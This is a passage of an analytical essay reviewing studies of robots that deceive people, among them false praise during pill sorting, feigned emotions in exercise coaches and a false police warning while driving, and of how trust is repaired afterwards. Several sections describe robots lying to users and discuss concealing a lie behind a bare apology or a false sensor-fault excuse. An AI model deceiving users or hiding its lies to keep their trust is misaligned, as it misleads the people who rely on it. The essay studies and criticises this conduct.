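Shim and Arkin tested a kinder deception in a 2016 experiment with 34 people aged 58 to 95. Participants sorted pills into weekly organisers while a recording read out strings of letters at random moments. After each string, they had to name its third-to-last letter. After each answer, a NAO robot made a happy or disappointed gesture. In a second session, a screen turned green or red instead.

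Half the participants always received honest feedback. For the other half, the robot began to celebrate wrong answers after the participant had made several mistakes. It did this about twice per person on average, and never more than three times, so most of its feedback was still true.

People who received the false praise reported less frustration (p = .044), time pressure (p = .009) and effort (p = .006). These were three of six workload questions, and only the effort result would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Shim and Arkin suggest that the encouragement made people more engaged, but lower effort could equally mean that they stopped trying so hard, because a robot that celebrates wrong answers gives them no reason to concentrate. The falsely praised group averaged 5.3 correct answers out of ten, compared with 6.6 in the honest group, although this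 difference was not significant.

Shim and Arkin's experiment supports the claim that a well-meant deception can make a task less frustrating, but it does not show that trust survives the deception. Participants rated the robot's feedback as more trustworthy than the screen's (4.42 against 4.02 out of 5). That comparison combines the honest and deceptive groups, so it shows only that people preferred a robot to a coloured light, not that kind lies increase trust. Shim and Arkin do not report whether false praise changed trust or whether anyone noticed it.

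### Robots that claim to have feelings

Studies of robot exercise coaches provide better evidence about trust. Winkle, Caleb-Solly and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing and Addressing Ethical Risk from Anthropomorphism and Deception*, report two studies with the humanoid robot Pepper. In the first, 92 people exercised with Pepper and could stop whenever they liked. One version of the robot said it was pleased to meet them and excited to work with them. Another claimed to share their preferences, such as for exercising alone or in company. People did significantly more repetitions with either version than with one that made socially neutral conversation.

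In the second study, 121 people watched videos of three versions of Pepper coaching an actor with arthritis. One gave only the exercises. Another claimed to have feelings and to sympathise with the patient. The third was friendly but open about being a machine. It mentioned that people had built and programmed it, and said that the patient's therapist would be impressed instead of claiming to be impressed itself.

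| Average rating (1 to 5) | Exercises only | Friendly and open about being a machine | Friendly and claimed feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 3.66 | 3.91 | 3.91 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.52 | 3.77 | 3.80 |
| Goodwill | 3.06 | 3.72 | 3.90 |
| Likeability | 3.31 | 3.87 | 4.02 |

Both friendly robots scored significantly higher than the plain one on all four ratings. Claiming to have feelings made the robot seem slightly more caring and likeable, but it added almost nothing to trustworthiness or expertise, and the two friendly robots did not differ significantly on either. Most of the gain in credibility therefore seems to have come from friendliness, which a designer could provide without having the robot claim emotions it doesn't have.

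Most of the online viewers said that none of the three robots was deceptive. People who had met the robot in person were more divided. The researchers first explained why its behaviour might count as deceptive, then asked participants to choose between "not deceptive", "deceptive but acceptable", "deceptive and unacceptable" and "not sure". Most chose one of the first two. Only 3 of the 52 who had met a robot that claimed feelings or shared preferences chose "deceptive and unacceptable". Nine of the 24 who had met the neutral robot also called it deceptive but acceptable, so the explanation may have led some people to call any talking robot deceptive.

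The interviews support different explanations for why people didn't mind. Some participants thought the robot was friendly in order to help them exercise, which fits the idea that they saw the deception as well meant. Others said it behaved as a human in the same job would. One pointed out that a therapist will ask how you are whether or not they want to see you, which suggests that people accept some pretence as part of a coach's or therapist's role.

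Many others said that Pepper was obviously a robot and was only following its program. These people may not have been deceived. Someone who never believed that Pepper was pleased to meet her has no false belief to discover, so her continued trust is weak evidence of how people react to deception. This fits Danaher's doubts about whether superficial state deception usually counts as deception.

Participants objected more to Pepper's feedback, which implied it was watching how well they exercised even though it could not assess their movements in any detail. The researchers had not planned to test this deception. One person found the robot deceptive and unacceptable because it was friendly at first but then didn't point out her mistakes, so it "didn't seem to have my best interests at heart". People may injure themselves if they rely on a coach's false claim to be checking their posture, whereas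 they can ignore its false claim to be excited.

Feigned emotion may also leave trust unharmed over a longer period, though the evidence is limited. In *Designing Ethical Social Robots* (van Maris, Zook and colleagues, 2020), Pepper taught residents of two retirement villages about the wonders of the ancient and modern worlds. Fourteen people completed eight sessions over four weeks. Ten of them met both a neutral version and an emotive one, which changed its voice, head position and gestures to seem happy or sad. Their trust in the two versions did not differ significantly, but a comparison of ten people could have detected only a large effect.

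After the researchers explained what they meant by emotional deception, three participants agreed that the robot had been deceptive. All three found this acceptable because a robot without emotion would have seemed too much like a machine. Two of them were the only participants who had become strongly attached to the robot. Their attachment may have made them forgiving, or they may have become attached because they liked robots that behave this way.

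### Which deceptions people permit

Surveys can show when people think it is acceptable for a robot to deceive, although they measure approval and not trust. Cruz, Chen and colleagues, in *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, analysed answers from 246 people in the United States in early 2023. Participants considered whether an instructor should give false encouragement to a 70-year-old learning to sort pills, and whether someone playing the board game Connect 4 with a child or a 70-year-old should lose on purpose or let the other player cheat. One group read about a human deceiver, another about a robot, and a third read about a robot and watched videos of it.

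| Share of answers that accepted the deception | Human | Robot, text | Robot, video |
|---|---|---|---|
| False encouragement with pills | 24% | 14% | 23% |
| Helping a 70-year-old win | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Helping a child win | 71% | 51% | 51% |

People were much more willing to accept deception in the game than with the pills. Those who opposed false encouragement most often said that a mistake with medicine could kill someone. Those who accepted the deception in the game tended to say that it would make the other player happy or that nothing serious was at stake. This fits the idea that the setting can make some deceptions acceptable, but Cruz and colleagues caution that the scenarios differed in more than their level of risk.

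Even in a game, only about half the answers accepted a robot that helped a child win, while 71% accepted a human who did the same. Different people judged the human and the robot, so some of this gap may be due to chance. Some of those who objected worried that the child would never learn to play or to lose gracefully, and others thought it patronising to let an older person win.

The answers about pills do not necessarily conflict with Shim and Arkin's experiment, in which false praise made a similar task less frustrating. Their robot praised answers to the letter questions and said nothing about the pills, so its lies could not hide a dangerous mistake. Their participants were also undecided about robot deception in principle. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they gave an average of 3.24 to the statement that a robot can hide or misrepresent information if this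 helps people. They were slightly more accepting when Shim and Arkin named a specific setting, such as medicine, education or search and rescue, and said that the deception would be strictly for people's benefit.

Even in medical settings, people's reactions to a robot's lie can vary. People who read about the care robot's lie to a widow with dementia approved of it on average, since the truth could only hurt her. But a person who sorts her own pills needs to know when she has made a mistake.

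### Trust that the robot has not earned

Deception may be more worrying when it doesn't reduce trust, because someone who never discovers it will keep relying on the robot more than she should. Van Maris and colleagues cite Sharkey and Sharkey's concern that care robots' social behaviour often doesn't match their abilities. An older person who thinks a robot understands her may follow its advice or tell it things she wants to keep private. A questionnaire would record her misplaced trust as a positive result for the robot.

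Sætra adds that kind lies have a downside even when they leave general trust intact. If a man always tells his partner that her outfit looks good, she may trust him as much as ever, but she can't rely on his opinion when she needs an honest one. Similarly, a robot that celebrates wrong answers can't help an older person notice that her memory is getting worse. A questionnaire about whether the robot is kind and dependable could fail to detect this loss at all.

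Sætra's larger concern is the effect on society. People cooperate partly because they expect others to tell the truth unless there is good reason to think otherwise. If robots often exploit this expectation, people who discover it may cooperate less with other people too. Sætra accepts that deception betrays no one when nobody expects the truth, as in a theatre or a market where both sides know the first price is a bluff. The wider harm is plausible, but an experiment lasting half an hour, or even four weeks, could not detect a change in a whole society's habits of trust.

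The philosopher Alistair Isaac and the computer scientist Will Bridewell defended white lies by robots in 2017. They argue that a robot must be able to deceive to fit into human society, where people constantly exaggerate, flatter and leave things unsaid to get along. They think the ethics of a statement depend on the motive behind it, not on whether it is true. Sætra cites research by Levine and Schweitzer in which lies told for another person's benefit increased trust between people in certain games. Levine and Schweitzer distinguish trust in someone's benevolence from trust in their integrity, so a kind lie could increase the first while damaging the second.

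Good motives are a strong defence for false remarks that nobody relies on. A robot coach that says it is pleased to meet a user does her no harm if she takes it as politeness. Good motives are a weaker defence when she needs the information, because they don't make a false report about her pills any more useful. She also can't see the motive. "You're doing brilliantly" would sound the same from a robot that a hospital programmed to keep her exercising as from one that a gym programmed to keep her paying.

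Researchers could test how much people's trust in a kind robot depends on not knowing about its lies. They could repeat the letter-question experiment, then tell half of the false-praise group that the robot had celebrated some of their mistakes. All participants would then answer more questions and, after each of the robot's gestures, bet a small sum on whether they had answered correctly. If those who knew about the lies still called the robot kind but no longer relied on its happy gestures when betting, they would have forgiven the deception without believing the robot again.

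## Can trust be restored once a robot has lied?

No experiment has shown a robot fully regaining people's trust after a lie, but few have tested it. *Trust repair* means what an agent says or does to regain trust after breaking it, such as apologising, denying the fault or explaining it. Most studies of trust repair have used robots that made mistakes rather than lied, so some of the best evidence on how the effect of a lie differs from that of a mistake comes from an experiment about people.

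### When a person lies

In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) had 262 people, nearly all aged 19 to 22, play seven rounds of the trust game with a partner they believed was real. In each round, the player could keep $6 or pass it on to be tripled. The researchers had fixed the partner's returns in advance at nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the other five. Players saw the partner's choice even in rounds when they kept their money, so everyone had the same evidence of how the partner behaved.

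Only the partner's messages differed. Before each of the first two rounds, the partner sent half the players a note falsely promising to return $12. Before the third round, the partner sent no message, an apology, a promise to return $9 every time, or both the apology and the promise.

Schweitzer and colleagues fitted a curve to each group's choices to estimate how many players would eventually pass the money if the partner kept behaving well. The percentages below are calculated from the earnings they published.

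| Message before round 3 | Would eventually pass, no earlier lies | Would eventually pass, after two lies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 52% |
| Promise | 90% | 60% |
| Apology | 92% | 58% |
| Promise and apology | 86% | 73% |

Two selfish rounds did little lasting damage to trust unless the partner also lied. Among players who received no later message, those with a lying partner were no less willing to pass in the third round than those whose partner had been selfish without lying. By the sixth round, they were 36 percentage points less willing, because the others had regained their trust much faster.

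The lies also made the partner's later promise less effective. A promise before the third round made players 58 percentage points more likely to pass if the partner had not lied, but only about 7 points more likely if the partner had. The apology made no significant difference to either group, but it expressed regret for "taking so much" and did not mention or explain the lies. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that an apology for the deception itself might have worked better.

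Some of the lasting damage to trust may have come from losing money. The false promises worked at first, so more of the deceived players passed their $6 in the second round and got nothing back. However, players who passed early tended to recover their trust faster, though they may have been more trusting to begin with.

The experiment also made trust easier to restore than it often is in life, because players who stopped passing money still saw their partner's good choices. A person who stops using a dishonest robot won't find out whether it has improved.

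### A false warning about police

Kantwon Rogers, Reiden Webber and Ayanna Howard tested apologies for a robot's lie in *Lying About Lying* (2023). In their driving simulation, 341 people online and 20 in person had to rush a friend to hospital. A robotic assistant said that it had detected police ahead and advised them to keep to the speed limit. When they arrived, they learned that there had been no police. They then asked the robot why it had given them false information, and it gave one of five replies:

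- "I am sorry."
- "I am sorry that I deceived you."
- An emotional apology "from the bottom of my heart", which also admitted the deception.
- An apology with an explanation, in which the robot said it had expected the driver to be reckless in such an emotional state and had lied to slow them down.
- "You have arrived at your destination", with no apology at all.

Trust fell whichever reply people heard, and no reply fully restored it. The bare "I am sorry", which did not admit the lie, did best. Among the three replies that did admit it, the one with an explanation did best.

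Rogers and colleagues think this is because people assume that false information from a robot is a system error until someone tells them it was a lie. A driver who hears only "I am sorry" can go on believing that a sensor failed. The three admissions told drivers something worse about the robot than they already knew, so the experiment compared different beliefs about what had happened as well as different apologies. But saying sorry seems to have helped too, because the reply without an apology also concealed the lie and did less well than "I am sorry".

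Reviewers have described this result in conflicting ways. Esposito and colleagues write that the bare apology left trust significantly lower than the other replies did. But they cite a comparison of changes in trust, and trust fell in every group, so a "lower" change could mean a smaller loss. They may have reversed the result. *AI Apology* (2024), a critical review of apologies by AI systems, describes the explanation as the only admission that did better than not admitting the lie. This fits the original finding if the comparison is with the robot that did not apologise.

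The review by Esposito and colleagues also seems to contain a slip about speeding. It reports that 45% of the drivers in person and 31% of those online complied with the robot's warning, while only 11% of people in a study without a robot exceeded the limit. If that were right, the warning would have made people more likely to speed. The figures make sense if 11% kept to the limit without a robot, rather than exceeded it. They would then roughly match a statement by Georgia Tech, the researchers' university, that the robot made people 3.5 times as likely not to speed, if that number is a ratio of odds.

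The group of 20 is far too small to compare five replies, so the ranking depends on the online drivers. They were rushing an imaginary friend to hospital, and the lie had no real consequences for them. A real driver whose friend had died on the way might not care how the robot apologised.

### What later studies add

The ranking of the five replies dates from 2023, and no later study seems to have repeated the experiment with a different lie or a physical robot. *What Happens When a Robot Lies to You?*, a doctoral dissertation (Rogers, 2024), continues the work on the aftermath of deception and also examines how people deal with deceptive agents over time. Most other recent research concerns errors or selfish acts, and it gives little reason to expect words alone to restore much trust.

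Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert combined 22 robot experiments, with 3,763 participants, that compared trust repair with no repair. They found a statistically significant benefit, Hindi (2025) reports in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*, but Esterwood called it "so small that it's not practically meaningful". Apologies and explanations worked best. But an average can hide large differences between situations. *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI*, an earlier survey by Esterwood and Robert, lists three studies in which apologies repaired trust, two in which they did not, and one in which an apology made matters worse.

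Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) found a more hopeful result in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*. They had 30 people work with a four-legged robot on two tasks based on construction work. After failing, the robot looked sad, apologised and asked for a second chance. People regained 44% of the trust they had lost in one task and 38% in the other. Most of the recovery was in their ratings of the robot's communication, while ratings of its competence recovered only partly. The robot had failed without lying, so people had no reason to think its apology was deceptive.

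Compensation may restore trust better than words do. In *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes*, it was the most effective response to the robot's repeated violations. It raised trust and willingness to work with the robot again, and it reduced discomfort. This makes sense after a lie, because a liar can easily apologise, whereas giving back what someone lost does not depend on being believed. If the robot repaid the woman in the cup game her 20 euros, she would still have reason to doubt its next tip.

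The evidence on denial is mixed. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) reports that denial caused more discomfort than apology or compensation, after lapses of both competence and integrity. In *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025), people played a game with a robot, and its denial of a mistake helped repair trust, as did justifying the mistake and promising to do better. Esterwood and Robert suggest in their survey that denial works only when there is some doubt about what happened, so it can't work well on someone who has just watched the robot drop a package. If so, lies about things people can't observe should be the easiest to deny, because the listener can't see what the robot knew when it spoke.

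### A robot that seems to have feelings

How well a robot's apology works may depend on whether the listener thinks a robot can be sorry. In *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) tested this with 400 people online. Each person worked in a virtual warehouse, checking the serial numbers on ten boxes that a robot fetched. For 320 of the participants, the robot brought the wrong box three times.

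After each error, the robot apologised ("I'm sorry I got the wrong box that time"), promised to do better, denied the error or stayed silent. It responded the same way every time with a given participant. The other 80 participants worked with a robot that made no errors.

Before the task, participants had answered questions about two aspects of the robot's mind. *Conscious experience* meant the capacity for feelings such as regret, fear or pain, and *intentional agency* meant the capacity to pursue goals, plan and control itself. The researchers then examined whether these beliefs predicted how much trust changed after each error and reply.

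| Robot's reply | Change in trust for each extra point of perceived conscious experience | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | +0.44 | < .001 |
| Denial | +0.32 | < .001 |
| Silence | +0.15 | .11 |
| Promise | −0.01 | .91 |

People who thought the robot could feel responded better to its apologies. Esterwood and Robert conclude the same about denials, but the evidence for that is weaker. People who saw more feeling in the robot also tended to keep more trust in it when it was silent, though not significantly so. The relationship between perceived feeling and trust differed significantly from the one for silence when the robot apologized, but not when it denied lying.

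Seeing the robot as an intentional agent had no detectable effect on how well any of the replies worked. The researchers had expected it to help, since a robot that can form intentions can intend to improve. They suggest that it may also make the robot seem more to blame, and so less sincere, which could cancel out the benefit.

This does not show that perceived intent is irrelevant after a lie. The questionnaire covered what participants thought the robot was capable of, not whether they thought it had brought the wrong box on purpose. A participant could believe the robot was capable of planning and still attribute the wrong box to a fault. The robot also gained nothing from the errors, so people had little reason to suspect a motive.

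The denial is an exception because it was untrue. The robot said, "I picked the correct box that time so something else must have gone wrong," when the participant could see that the numbers didn't match. Although the experiment was about mistakes, this group heard something very like a lie after each mistake. But they could have taken the denial as another error, thinking the robot had misread the label.

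Given these results, designers could make apologies more effective by making robots seem more conscious. But if the robot feels nothing, this is superficial state deception, a concern Esterwood and Robert raise themselves. The same objection applies to the emotional apology in the driving study, in which the robot said it was sorry from the bottom of its heart.

### Giving a good reason

A *justification* differs from an explanation because it cites a value that the act was meant to serve. "I lied because my program selected that sentence" explains a lie, while "I lied because the truth would have frightened you" also defends it.

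Rosero (2023), in *Using Justifications to Mitigate Loss in Human Trust*, tested justifications in the largest study that Esposito and colleagues reviewed. Justifications citing the robot's mental states reportedly reduced moral blame and softened the loss of moral trust, in some cases even when people disagreed with the robot's decision. The three-page paper gives no specific statistical tests, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

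*The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments, with 3,596 participants in total, on robots that had to break one norm to follow another. Justifications reduced disapproval and restored perceived trustworthiness more than mere explanations did.

This may help explain how the admissions ranked in the driving study. The robot that explained itself also gave a kind motive, saying it had lied to stop an upset driver from being reckless. People may have responded to the kindness rather than the extra information. A study could test this with a robot that gives an equally full but selfish explanation, such as that its manufacturer pays less in insurance claims when customers drive slowly. If trust fell further, it would mean that good motives repair trust and that openness alone does little.

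A justification for a lie also raises a doubt that an apology for a dropped box does not. The listener has just learned that the robot says false things when it thinks they will have a good effect, and its account of its motives may be one of them. She can check whether there were police on the road, but not whether the robot was worried about her driving. If the robot claims a motive it did not have, it is trying to repair trust with another deception.

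### Lies that give themselves away

In *RoboLeaks*, Esposito and colleagues propose limiting the damage to trust while the robot is lying instead of repairing it afterwards. People sometimes show involuntary signs of strain when they lie, which psychologists call *leakage*. Robots would be programmed to show similar signs on purpose when they tell a kind lie, to hint that they are lying.

They planned to test this with the code-breaking game Mastermind. In two versions, a robot called Furhat, which has a projected face, would praise a student's guesses whether or not they were good. In one of these it would stay calm. In the other it would widen its eyes as if afraid, blink 50% more often, raise its pitch slightly, hesitate and repeat words. In a third version it would give only accurate feedback. They predicted that students would trust the honest robot most and the calm liar least, with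 the nervous liar in between. Nobody had tested this prediction when they published the proposal in March 2025.

Students may not read the signs as intended. Human signs of lying are unreliable, and the paper cites research by Levine in which only higher pitch and wider pupils were particularly dependable. A robot that stammers and repeats words may seem to have a faulty speech system. Suspicious players of whack-a-mole similarly tended to think the referee was malfunctioning.

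A more basic problem is that false praise is supposed to encourage students, and it can't do that if they learn to read the signs and know the praise is false. If they don't notice the signs, the robot is no more transparent than before. Esposito and colleagues hope that the signs can work subconsciously, but it is unclear how subconscious signs would help someone decide whether to believe the robot.

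The signs could even make other lies more convincing. Suppose one in ten of a robot's compliments is false, and it looks nervous during nine out of ten false compliments but never during a true one. A student who knows this should give a calm compliment only about a 1% chance of being false, compared with 10% if the robot never showed signs. Whoever controls the robot could then switch the signs off for the most important lie.

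### The reply that hides the intent

If the driving study's result holds, a robot that has lied best protects trust by letting people go on thinking it made a mistake. The explosion experiment by Kox and colleagues suggests the same, although its robot did not lie. The robot repaired moral trust by blaming its sensor, but not by admitting to a choice. A robot that had chosen the dangerous route could therefore have regained more trust by falsely blaming its sensor.

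A company could end up with such a robot without wanting to deceive anyone. If the company tested several replies on customers and kept the one with the highest trust ratings, it would probably choose "I am sorry" over an honest admission. The shop robot that learned to say "last one in stock" went wrong in the same way.

The driver has just asked why the robot misinformed her, and "I am sorry" doesn't answer her. The reply is not false in the way the warning about police was, but if the designers chose it because she would assume the robot was faulty, they are deceiving her again.

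A driver who thinks a sensor failed, when in fact the robot lied, may have the sensor repaired and then believe the robot's next warning. If she knows that the robot lies when it judges her too upset to drive well, she can check what it tells her in an emergency and still rely on its directions to the supermarket. An admission destroys some trust that she would be better off without, so judging the robot's replies by which one scores highest on a trust questionnaire will favour the wrong reply.

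The advantage of hiding the lie may also disappear if she finds out later. She would then have two deceptions to forgive, and the human trust game suggests that she would put little trust in the robot's next promise. Researchers could test this by extending the driving experiment. Some participants would hear a bare apology and learn the truth a few drives later, while others would hear the full explanation at once. Both groups would then receive a series of accurate warnings, and the researchers would record how often participants slowed down. In the trust game, about half of the deceived players would eventually have passed their money again after consistent good behaviour alone. It is still unknown whether people would give a robot the same chance.
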